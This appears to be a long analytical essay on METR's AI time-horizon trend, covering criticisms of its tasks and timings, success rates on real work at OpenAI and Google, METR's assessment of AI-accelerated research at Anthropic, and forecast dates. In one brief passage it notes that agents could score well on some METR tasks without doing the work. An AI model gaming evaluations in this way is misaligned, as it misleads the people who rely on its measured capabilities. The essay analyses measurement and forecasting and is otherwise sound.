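Nguyen and Fithian don't calculate a new doubling time and say they don't challenge the exponential growth. Their estimates don't use release dates, so the method doesn't force the horizons onto a straight line. The long-run doubling time should barely change, because the horizons of the earliest and latest models hardly change. Trends that begin in 2023 or 2024, including the one behind the 89-day estimate, are less secure. Many of their early models lie in the flat stretch, where a small difference in ability can shift the horizon by several doublings.

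### The tasks and the people METR timed

Witkin rejects much more than the curve fitting. In the comments under his article at Transformer, he claims that nobody should change their mind because of METR's chart unless they doubted that AI was getting any better at software engineering.

Witkin argues, in part, that the tasks are unrealistic. No model had a success rate above 30% on the messier half of METR's original tasks, and he thinks this should have been the headline result. He also suspects that models had seen some of the answers. Of the 35 task families he could identify, 11 had public solutions, and another 10 had public tasks but no public solutions.

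Witkin's harshest criticism is about the measurements of how long humans took on the tasks. METR recruited 140 engineers for HCAST, mainly through its employees' professional networks. For the 97 HCAST tasks in the original paper, it had 286 successful attempts, or about three per task. Witkin argues that three acquaintances of METR's staff can't represent software engineers in general. METR also paid them by the hour, so they earned more if they took longer.

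Bonuses made the pay scheme less perverse than that suggests. An engineer who succeeded got a bonus of half the hourly rate times the average time for the task, and the fastest got a further bonus of the full rate times that average. At $100 an hour, on a task that takes two hours on average, an engineer who finishes first in an hour and a half earns $450, while one who succeeds in three hours earns $400 (calculated). But Witkin's worry has some basis, because people who know they won't be the fastest still gain $100 from each extra hour.

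METR accepts much of this criticism. Its January note, written by one of the paper's main authors, answers critics in general without naming Witkin. He had "no idea" whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and agreed that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would have been faster. He also accepted that METR's tasks may favour AI. Developers can train a model on any task that a program can score, so a test scored this way would overstate real performance unless it was more realistic than the developers' own training tasks.

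The note defends the slope, arguing that the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, so even an error that grows with length would not affect the doubling time much. If the longest tasks really take a third of the time METR assigned to them, while the times for the shortest are correct, the range covers 11.7 doublings instead of 13.3, and a doubling time of 207 days becomes about 235 (calculated).

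That defence is much weaker for recent years. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6 came out a year apart, with horizons of 1 and 12 hours, so the horizon doubled every 3.3 months. If the long tasks behind the later figure actually take a third of the assigned time, the horizon rose only to 4 hours, and the doubling time was six months (calculated). The note credits Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, with pointing out that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so METR could be misjudging the acceleration of 2025.

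*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, also finds the slope more trustworthy than the horizons. It carries the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results, including failed attempts and tasks that nobody had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 if the people METR timed were all faster or all slower than typical engineers by about as much as individual engineers differ from each other.

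The post could not test whether METR's stronger engineers tended to attempt the harder tasks. If they did, the long tasks would take an average engineer longer than METR's times suggest, and the horizon would have grown faster than METR's trend line shows. The author has asked METR for the data needed to check this. AI wrote nearly all of the code for the analysis, which has had no formal review, but the result matches METR's own checks.

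METR can also cite its study of other domains, where horizons grew at similar rates. Witkin doesn't accept this as independent support. He argues that many of those benchmarks rely on guesses of how long tasks take humans, that their tasks are no more realistic, and that developers train their models heavily for all of the benchmarks.

The evidence on real work partly supports Witkin. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met its standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores. Naam's comparison with OpenAI's internal data suggests that horizons on real work also grow more slowly. But a conclusion of zero goes too far, because a consistent error in the estimates of how long humans take wouldn't change the doubling time, and the ECI, which doesn't use those estimates, also shows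 fast progress. Witkin's criticisms are strong reasons to doubt that a 12-hour horizon describes what an agent can do in a firm, but weaker reasons to doubt that performance on the tasks used to measure horizons has improved at a regular pace.

### Whether equal steps are equal gains

Even if everyone agreed on the tasks and the timings, it would be unclear what it means for capability to double. Gregory Lewis argues that AI capability has no good scale, in an essay that Nguyen and Fithian list among the critiques of METR's chart. On a thermometer, going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same change as going from 20 to 30, but no measure of AI capability is known to have equal steps like these.

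In an invented example, a test has 100 tasks, ten each at lengths of 1 minute, 2 minutes, 4 minutes and so on up to 512 minutes. Each year's best model completes every task up to a certain length and fails all the longer ones.

| Year | Tasks completed | Longest task completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 minutes |
| 2 | 40 | 8 minutes |
| 3 | 60 | 32 minutes |
| 4 | 80 | 128 minutes |

The score grows linearly, by 20 tasks a year, while the length of the longest task grows exponentially, quadrupling each year. Both columns describe the same models and results, so the table can't show which kind of growth is real.

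METR's data show much the same pattern. Nguyen and Fithian's method gives each model an ability score that depends only on which tasks it can do. Once rescaled, these scores almost equal the logarithms of METR's horizons, and they match METR's chart better than the horizons the same method produces. So the straight line on the chart could equally well show ability rising by a steady amount each year.

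Measuring capability in hours leads to odd conclusions if taken literally. METR's horizon grew by more than six and a half hours from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, which is more than all the progress from the first computers to Claude Opus 4.5. The same step is a little over one doubling, after about 13 since GPT-2 (calculated). Few people who used both models would say that the newer one was more than twice as capable.

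An exponential trend may arise because the time a person needs can rise very steeply as a task gets harder. The maintainers of METR's software fixed issues up to 18 times as fast as contractors did, but that doesn't make them 18 times as intelligent. If time grows exponentially with difficulty, a model that improves by equal steps in difficulty will have an exponentially growing horizon.

A change in the type of task could have produced part of the speed-up in 2024. If a model's success rate on a single step rises from 95% to 97%, its success rate on a 20-step task rises from 36% to 54% (calculated). METR's shortest tasks are single steps and its longer ones are chains of steps, so steady progress on each step could look like an acceleration as the best models moved from the short tasks to the long ones. Many of the newer benchmarks in the ECI also require long reasoning, so the two measures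 may share this distortion. Their agreement about 2024 would then be weaker evidence than it seems.

The best reply is that hours have a practical meaning, whatever they reveal about intelligence, because firms buy work by the hour. A firm can predict when an agent will be able to do a month's work as long as the trend in hours continues, whether ability itself is growing linearly or exponentially.

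The objection still affects what a firm should expect from each doubling. METR notes that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work that AI can take over. An agent with twice the horizon may need help half as often, but it gets stuck on harder problems that take a person longer to sort out. In a hypothetical project that used to need eight interventions of ten minutes and now needs four of fifteen, the person's time falls from 80 minutes to 60, which is a reduction of a quarter instead of a half.

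It also weakens the reason for extrapolating. The line is straight because difficulty has so far risen fairly evenly with the logarithm of the time tasks take people. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason this must hold for tasks longer than METR's, which take people up to 30 hours. Beyond that length, even if AI keeps improving at the same rate, the horizon will grow more slowly if difficulty rises more steeply, and much faster if difficulty levels off.

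### The case for growth faster than exponential

Some forecasters expect difficulty to rise more slowly as tasks get longer. To go from one-minute to one-hour tasks, an agent has to learn to plan, test its work and recover from mistakes. An agent that can manage a week-long project already has these skills, so a month-long project may require few new ones. The next doubling would then take less time than the one before.

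METR accepts that horizons would have to grow this way before AI could do everything that people can. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, suggests that AI might reach that point not far beyond a one-year horizon, because people may be able to split even very complex problems into pieces that each take a person a year. An agent that can do any one-year task might then be able to do everything in its field.

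Compounding errors can produce the same result. If an agent's error rate per step falls from 5% to 4%, 3%, 2% and 1% in successive years, the number of steps it has a 50% chance of completing without error rises from 14 to 17, 23, 34 and 69. If the error rate reaches zero the year after, there is no limit. If the error rate instead halves each year, the number of steps doubles each year, which is ordinary exponential growth (all figures calculated). The shape of the curve therefore depends on how quickly the last few errors disappear.

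A small change in the pace of doubling has large effects in the long run. The table starts from a 12-hour horizon and a first doubling that takes four months (calculated).

| Each further doubling takes | A month's work (160 hours) | About six years' work (12,000 hours) | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 13 months | 26 months | 40 months |
| The same time | 15 months | 40 months | Never |
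| 10% more time than the last | 17 months | 64 months | Never |

The shape of the curve hardly matters for month-long tasks, but it matters more than anything else for projects that take years. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, includes a parameter for this shape in its model. METR notes that changing this parameter alone can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data for estimating it.

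Growth would also accelerate if AI systems sped up the research that improves them. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's November study of Anthropic. The study found that the company's index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* acknowledges that the public models alone could show a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview, followed by growth at the old rate. A lasting change of pace looks more likely only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, and outsiders can't check those results.

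The record so far gives little support for growth much faster than exponential. As Ge and colleagues note, METR's original paper found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. *AI 2027* included a faster-than-exponential line that put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, as a reader pointed out in the comments on tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025). GPT-5 had just been measured at 25 minutes, and Claude Mythos Preview reached only 3 hours 6 minutes in spring 2026.

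Curves that reach infinity are also extremely sensitive near the end. The horizon in the title of the forum thread *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* is about 845,000 years (calculated). A commenter replied that a model with that result must have the wrong parameters or be wrong altogether, and expected growth to be exponential until the last few doublings. That version is hard to refute because it predicts the same growth as an ordinary exponential until shortly before the end.

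### Observations that would separate the hypotheses

New models will reveal an S-curve fairly quickly once it has passed its inflection point. If the horizon initially doubles every four months, it takes about 13 months to go from half of the ceiling to 90%, and by then it is only a tenth of what it would be on the exponential. If reasoning did reach its inflection point in June 2026, the gap should be obvious by the summer of 2027. Growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time is harder to detect. After one year the horizon would be only 1.3 times the exponential's level, well within METR's error bars, but after two years it would be more than six times that level (all calculated).

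These comparisons need tasks long enough to measure the newest models, with the same tasks and scoring rules throughout.

Researchers could test the claim about skills now by giving the same existing agents tasks that take people a day, a week and a month, and comparing the success rates. If success falls as steeply between a week and a month as it does between an hour and a day, longer tasks are still getting harder at the usual rate. If it barely falls, the horizon could soon grow faster than exponentially even with steady progress in AI. Researchers would need to measure how long people actually take on the long tasks, preferably timing both experienced staff and contractors to see whether the gap between the two groups changes with task length.

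Testing Witkin's objection requires tasks that a program can't score. METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgement, and according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models remain weaker on them than on programming. A single round of results can't show a trend. If later models improve on these tasks at the rate METR has usually measured, the exponential applies to them too, with a delay. If they don't, it applies only to tasks that are easy to check.

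The dispute about units is the hardest to settle with another benchmark. Firms could compare the value of the work they hand over to AI before and after each doubling of the horizon. If that value also doubles, their gains are growing exponentially along with the hours. The ECI's straight line better describes their gains if each doubling adds about the same amount of value.

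## Autumn 2026: longer tests and the laboratories' own records

METR addressed two of these gaps on 20 November 2026, when it published results on longer tasks (TH2) and on tasks that depend on judgement. That autumn, OpenAI and Google released figures on how often agents succeed at their researchers' own work, and Anthropic let METR examine its internal data. The companies' records cover real projects, which benchmarks can only simulate, but each company chose what to make public.

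### Longer tasks, and tasks that need judgement

The best models could already do some of the hardest tasks in TH1.1, so METR needed longer ones to find where the models begin to fail. METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The new doubling time is about 110 days (calculated), between METR's January estimates of 89 days since 2024 and 131 days since 2023.

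The new figure supports neither the prediction that the trend would collapse once the tasks got longer nor the extrapolation of the 89 days. It can't show whether the newest models have started to fall below the line, because a trend fitted to several years of models is slow to reflect a recent change.

According to the update's full title, capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". One reason is that METR has to rely more on estimates of human time as the tasks get longer. If it overestimated the times for the longest tasks by a factor of two, the newest horizons would be twice as long as they should be, and AI would be 3.6 months behind where the chart places it. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%, but wider intervals would not reveal a consistent error in those times.

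Models did worse than people on tasks that depend on judgement, such as designing evaluations. An evaluation's designer has to decide which ability to test and foresee how a model could score well without having that ability. METR has found this hard, since agents could score well on some of its own tasks without doing the work. A model can write excellent code for a test and still be poor at deciding what the test should contain.

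Judgement is also hard to score. The experts who compared products for GDPval agreed with each other 71% of the time. If two graders with independent errors agree that often on a pass or fail, each is right about 82% of the time. A single grader would then pass a perfect agent only 82% of the time (calculated), so an 80% horizon would require almost flawless work and nobody could measure a 90% horizon. METR would need several graders per attempt, which would make already expensive tasks cost more.

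### Success rates at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published the most detailed record of agents doing real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) appeared in November as an update to a report from September, and covers the coding agents that the company's own researchers use. It includes these estimates of how often agents complete research tasks on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth in the odds of success (calculated) |
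|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2.9x |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 3.6x |

In OpenAI's September figures, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Agents also rarely did any high-level planning. An agent that needs one correction halfway through a task may still save a researcher most of a day, but somebody has to be available to notice the problem.

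Success varied even more with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models for users. The odds of success were about 11 times higher for monitoring than for inference code. On METR's tasks, where each doubling of length lowers the log-odds by about 0.6, a gap that large would require four doublings, or a 16-fold difference in length (calculated). Length may explain some of the gap, since the published breakdown by kind of work does not hold length constant. Still, the kind of work could affect success as much as a year of progress, and a manager who knows only how long a task takes lacks that information.

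In the earlier example of the cost formula for checked delegation, handing over a $400 task with a $100 check saved money if the success rate was above 30%. At the rates reported here, monitoring would clear that threshold easily and launching would clear it narrowly, but inference code would fall short. Actual costs will differ, and an agent that misses a fault in a large training run could waste far more money than the check costs.

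OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily despite the failures. At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the median researcher's use came to $2,400 a day in October, 62% more than in September, and use at the 90th percentile came to $23,000 a day, 105% more. METR assumed that programmers cost $150 an hour, or $1,200 for an eight-hour day, so the median researcher's agents would cost an outside firm as much as two such programmers (calculated). OpenAI itself pays only the cost of running the models.

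OpenAI also surveyed researchers on what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. If a team lost 40% of its staff, each remaining member would have to do 1.67 times as much work to maintain the team's output (calculated). That is similar to the gain of 1.4 to 2 times that METR found in its survey of technical workers, and calls for the same caution, because nobody actually had to give anything up.

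Google DeepMind released a similar chart of success by task length with its Gemini Argon model. The chart covers a single period, so it shows how well agents performed but not how fast they were improving.

### Horizons of minutes

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, used the two companies' figures to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it are badly misleading. Naam is a futurist and science fiction author who expects AI to advance very quickly by ordinary standards, so he isn't dismissing the technology. He calculated the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time and compared it with the 80% horizon that models should have according to their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index:

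| Source of the tasks | 80% horizon on real work | Ratio of the benchmark-based estimate to it | Benchmark-based estimate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 16 minutes | 33 | about 9 hours |
| Google | about 9 minutes | 41 | about 6 hours |

Naam raised the success rates behind the OpenAI figure to allow for the fact that researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and the agents' tools sometimes break. The difference between the two companies' figures is less than one doubling and is weak evidence of whose models are better.

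The benchmark side of the comparison is also an estimate, because Naam converted index scores into hours with his rule of thumb of five points per doubling. The longest 80% horizon that METR had measured on TH1.1 was 3 hours 6 minutes, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is about 12 times OpenAI's 16 minutes and 21 times Google's 9 minutes (calculated). The ratio is probably higher for a model as strong as those in use at OpenAI in October, but the figure of 33 is not a measurement.

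Much of the remaining gap could come from whose working time is used to measure a task's length. METR times people who are new to the code, and its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. Naam mentions a gap of up to ten times between a generally skilled programmer and a specialist, and acknowledges that METR and *AI 2027* had expected something like it. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own experienced researchers, familiarity alone would account for most or all of a 12-fold difference. Dividing the ratio of 33 by ten leaves 3.3, which could easily come from work messier than METR's tasks.

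This explains the gap but doesn't remove it. A firm that wants to know how much of its experienced staff's work it can hand over to AI needs the shorter horizons, which are measured in those employees' time. The shorter horizons are also consistent with Hong's test on Epoch AI's own work, which no model passed.

### Fast growth at 50%, slow growth at 80%

A constant gap between the benchmark and real-work horizons would only delay the trend. A ratio of 33 is a delay of about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest rate (calculated). But Naam claims that the gap is growing. In a September guest post on the blog Noahpinion, he estimated OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work at about 15 minutes in July, when the benchmark-based estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was four hours, a ratio of 16. By the November article the ratio had doubled, while the horizon on real work had barely changed. The two ratios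 are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI had changed its method in between and Naam had added his adjustment.

OpenAI's own success rates look much less stagnant. The reason becomes clear from a rough reconstruction of the curve for each month. Assume that a typical task in each group lies at the geometric middle of its range, 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 39 minutes, and draw METR's logistic curve through the two points. This gives the length of task that agents could complete at any success rate (all figures calculated):

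| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doublings in seven months | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 5 h 39 min | 39 h | 2.8 | 2.5 months |
| 30% | 2 h | 8 h | 2.0 | 3.5 months |
| 50% | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 1.4 | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 min | 16 min | 0.4 | 19 months |

At the success rates OpenAI published, from 13% to 46%, the horizon grew by 1.5 to 2.8 doublings, which is close to the pace of METR's benchmark or faster. At an 80% success rate, it barely grew. The results therefore support both the people who see rapid exponential growth and Naam, who sees little growth.

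The curve of success against task length became flatter between March and October. Doubling the length of a task lowered the log-odds of success by 0.69 in March and by 0.46 in October. Agents got much better at long tasks and only slightly better at short ones. On METR's original tasks, by contrast, the 50% and 80% horizons had risen at almost the same speed.

The bottom row is sensitive to small changes in the data, because neither of OpenAI's two groups had a success rate near 80%. If the October rate for the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the calculated 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and with 37% it would be less than ten minutes. The 50% horizon would move only between 2 hours 6 minutes and 2 hours 19 minutes. Naam's estimate has a firmer basis, since OpenAI also reports results for short tasks. From January to July, its agents completed 86% of tasks under 15 minutes without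 help.

Faulty tasks could explain part of the slow progress at 80%. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. If one in five is impossible, no agent can score above 80% (calculated). Naam's adjustment deals with this in principle, but the result depends on how many such tasks there are. Vague requests are also part of normal work. An employee who gets one asks what the manager meant, and if an agent guesses instead, that failure matters to the firm, even if a benchmark designer would throw out the task.

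Researchers may also have changed which tasks they give to agents. When agents improve, people tend to give them harder tasks of the same length, which lowers the success rate. People also learn to avoid tasks that agents always fail, which raises it. Spending on agents rose 62% in a month, so the mix of tasks probably changed too. OpenAI could separate these effects by running each new model on a fixed sample of tasks from March.

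Which row of the table matters to a firm depends on whether it can check the result. Where a 30% success rate is enough, the longest task worth handing over at OpenAI grew from about two hours to a full working day between March and October. If nobody will check the output, the firm needs a success rate of 80% or more, and at that level the limit was 15 minutes in both months.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

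Four researchers from METR, an outside group, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out whether the company's progress had accelerated and how much of any acceleration came from AI. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, counts of code changes, and spending on agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees.

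METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns well-specified tasks. It estimates a 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), using the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress had roughly doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. This range is wider because the confidence interval covers only noise in the scores, not doubts about whether the index measures the right thing.

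METR estimated that AI accounts for about 80% of that acceleration. If so, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the earlier pace, and AI multiplied it by a further 1.6 (calculated). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, with AI's contribution growing later.

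Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company for relying on a staff survey, citing its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and people's poor judgement of such gains.

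Even if individuals gain 12-fold, the company may gain much less. By the formula for a process with several steps, also used for software releases, if AI made 41% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go 1.6 times as fast (calculated). The unchanged part could include waiting for experiments to finish, deciding which ones to run and persuading colleagues to use the results.

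### Other explanations for the speed-up

The estimate depends on few models, three of which are unreleased and finished training between July and October. Before METR had results for those three, the document that Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model reported an acceleration of 1.7 times, according to Infobae. The three models raised it to 1.9, which suggests that the result does not depend entirely on them, although they matter a lot for deciding what kind of change took place.

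A single jump and a lasting change of pace can look the same over one year. If a company's score used to rise by 10 points a year and then rises by 19, its pace may have nearly doubled, in which case it would gain 19 points again the next year. Or one unusually good model may have added nine points once, and the next year's gain would return to 10. Only the unreleased models make a lasting change look more likely than a single jump that came with Claude Mythos Preview.

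Naam objects that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. Public data gives him some support. Epoch AI's index of the best models from all companies has risen steadily since September 2024, so if one company doubled its pace, the frontier didn't visibly accelerate. But by the summer of 2026, Claude models were at or near the top of that index, and catching up can't explain gains a company makes after taking the lead. Such gains would show up in the unreleased models, which the index leaves out.

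Spending may also explain the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of it but leave open how much came from AI. This can be consistent with METR, which ruled out faster growth in training compute, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and the experiments that precede a training run. Some of the spending also goes on agents. When a laboratory pays for thousands of dollars of agent work per researcher each day, the resulting progress comes from both AI and a bigger budget, so how to divide it between them is partly a matter of definition.

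METR acknowledges that growth may have been unusually slow in the comparison period, 2023 to 2025, in which case a return to normal would look like acceleration. OpenAI's published records from initial training offer some indirect evidence. They show its models' log-perplexity, the loss used in scaling laws. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that this loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Most of the progress in those years came from reasoning and other post-training. The loss fell again from GPT-5.3 onwards, with a large improvement by GPT-6.2.

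If Anthropic went through something similar, part of its acceleration could come from renewed gains in initial training. But Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of the company's measurements. OpenAI concedes that it had little text that the models had not seen in training. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, it also changed how it splits text into tokens, which can shift the loss without any change in ability.

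The choice of baseline affects whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it has set itself for managing dangerous capabilities. The threshold is AI-driven progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's findings that the company has probably crossed it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and was giving her own opinion. Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. If its fastest earlier rate was 20% above METR's baseline, the measured acceleration would be a factor of 1.6 instead of 1.9 (calculated), some way below the threshold of 2.

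The index may also exaggerate progress because its tasks are easy to verify. METR's November tests support this, since models remained behind people where the work depended on judgement. A company could double its pace on such an index while the hardest parts of research sped up much less.

### What outsiders can check

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR could freely share its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The published evidence is therefore weaker than what METR saw, and readers can't tell by how much.

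Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would give competitors a plan for going faster and so increase the risks that concern METR. He agreed with many of the conclusions and said that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research.

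That argument applies well to training methods but is less convincing for simple results such as success rates by task length, which OpenAI and Google have published. Naam calls Anthropic's secrecy irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace.

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such assessments, but AI companies give it access to their models and data, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Critics quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) doubt that a group can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Anthropic plans to give six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. Unlike a bank dealing with its examiners, Anthropic could withdraw that access.

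METR does not seem to have simply told Anthropic what it wanted to hear. It wrote that the company's public risk report from August understated the acceleration at the time. Its researchers had also not expected to find much acceleration, so they were not defending an earlier prediction. But neither point makes up for the missing data. Cotra, who takes the result very seriously, has asked for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

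### From faster research back to the trend

AI assistance is the only possible cause of the speed-up that could strengthen itself, because better models speed up research and faster research produces better models. OpenAI uses the term recursive self-improvement for any process in which AI accelerates the development of later AI, and by that definition it has begun. Others reserve the term for an AI system that designs and builds its successor without people. Anthropic employees told METR that research sped up mainly because AI assisted them, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part. Anthropic's chart of its own research, which Naam reproduces, shows that AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the tasks and completed none autonomously.

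Whether the process speeds up also depends on how quickly research gets harder. Steady progress in AI probably takes more and more effort, as Bloom and colleagues found for chips, because researchers use up the easier ideas.

In a simple model, each step of progress increases both the effective research effort, because AI helps more, and the effort that the next step requires. If effective effort rises by 40% per step and the requirement by 20%, each step takes 14% less time than the last. If the first step takes six months, an infinite series of steps would take three and a half years in total. If the requirement rises by 60% instead, each step takes 14% longer, so progress slows even though AI helps more with each step (all figures calculated). A laboratory can therefore benefit greatly from AI without setting off an accelerating loop.

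Researchers disagree about which case applies. In September, before METR's assessment appeared, Naam estimated that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In the simplest version of such a loop, each unit of progress leads to another 0.1 to 0.2 units, which in turn lead to less. The total comes to between 1.1 and 1.25 units (calculated), so the feedback helps but soon fades. Naam accepts that forecasters have often underestimated AI and that he might be doing so too. Cotra extrapolates that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, progress would become extremely rapid within a year. She calls that extrapolation naive, and a single year of faster growth can't confirm it.

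A measured speed-up of about twofold shows how much AI helps now. It does not settle the dispute, which is about how that help will change with the next generation of models. Repeated estimates of AI's contribution, made with the same method, would be far more informative than a single, more precise estimate. OpenAI's task data already provide a partial series, with mixed results. Agents are taking on much longer tasks, which should increase their contribution, but researchers still have to check nearly everything that takes more than a few minutes.

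Computing power could also limit the loop. Agents can propose and program experiments faster than people, but each experiment has to run on chips that other projects also need. If running experiments takes half of a research project's time, even infinitely fast agents could only double its pace. METR saw no sign that shortages of compute, data or new algorithms would stop further progress within twelve months. It was not confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the eleven weeks. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of them.

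## 2025 to late 2026: the dates that forecasters drew from the trend

Most forecasters work from the same few measurements of AI, but their dates for when it could take over whole tasks, jobs or occupations range from 2027 to the next century. Part of this range comes from the doubling formula, whose results vary widely with the starting horizon and the success rate.

### How a date follows from a doubling time

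The table shows how many doublings separate an agent's present horizon from a week's or a month's work. All the dates are calculated, using either the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 (the faster pace) or METR's original seven months (the slower pace).

| Starting horizon | Target | Doublings | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
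| 16 hours at 50% success, METR's tasks (April 2026) | 167 hours (a month) | 3.4 | 12 months: April 2027 | 24 months: April 2028 |
| 3.1 hours at 80% success, METR's tasks (April 2026) | 40 hours (a week) | 3.7 | 13 months: May 2027 | 26 months: June 2028 |
| 16 minutes at 80% success, OpenAI's own work (October 2026) | 40 hours (a week) | 7.2 | 26 months: December 2028 | 51 months: January 2031 |

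The horizons on METR's tasks belong to Claude Mythos Preview, and the 16 minutes are Naam's estimate for the work of OpenAI's researchers.

If a firm's work resembled METR's and the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, the firm would wait 13 months for AI to do week-long tasks with 80% reliability. If it accepted 50% reliability, it would wait only five months. At 80%, the wait would grow to 26 months if the doubling time were seven months, or if the doubling time were still 3.6 months but the firm's work resembled OpenAI's. An accurate doubling time is therefore of limited use unless the firm knows equally well how long a task AI can already do in its own work.

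Even on METR's own tasks, the starting point is uncertain. ErnestScribbler found that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, which would move every date by four months at the faster pace and eight at the slower one (calculated). Estimates from different sources are much further apart. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index of benchmarks to estimate that the best models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That is more than 100 times Naam's 16 minutes, a difference of about two years at 3.6 months per doubling.

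The dates for OpenAI's work also assume that real work follows the benchmark trend. If the doubling time is instead 19 months, a very uncertain figure reconstructed from OpenAI's success rates, AI would not be able to do week-long tasks until 2038 (calculated).

### Forecasts made in 2025

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended METR's trend line and projected that AI would complete month-long software tasks with 50% success by mid-2029. Getting there from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes takes 7.4 doublings of 207 days each (calculated). The projection assumes that the long-run trend continues unchanged.

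Anthropic was far more optimistic that month. In advice to the White House, it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities matching those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives reasons to doubt this forecast. The date can't come from extending METR's trend, which at that time put even month-long programming tasks more than two years later. Anthropic must have expected progress to speed up greatly or to look quite different from METR's chart. Public evidence from November 2026 gives little sign that the forecast is about to come true, since agents at OpenAI still failed at most research tasks of four to eight hours.

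*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI going from fully automating programming to superintelligence in a year. According to Naam, by late 2026 its agents complete tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 tasks that take more than a year, on a scale like METR's. That pace requires both faster-than-exponential growth and AI that speeds up its own development.

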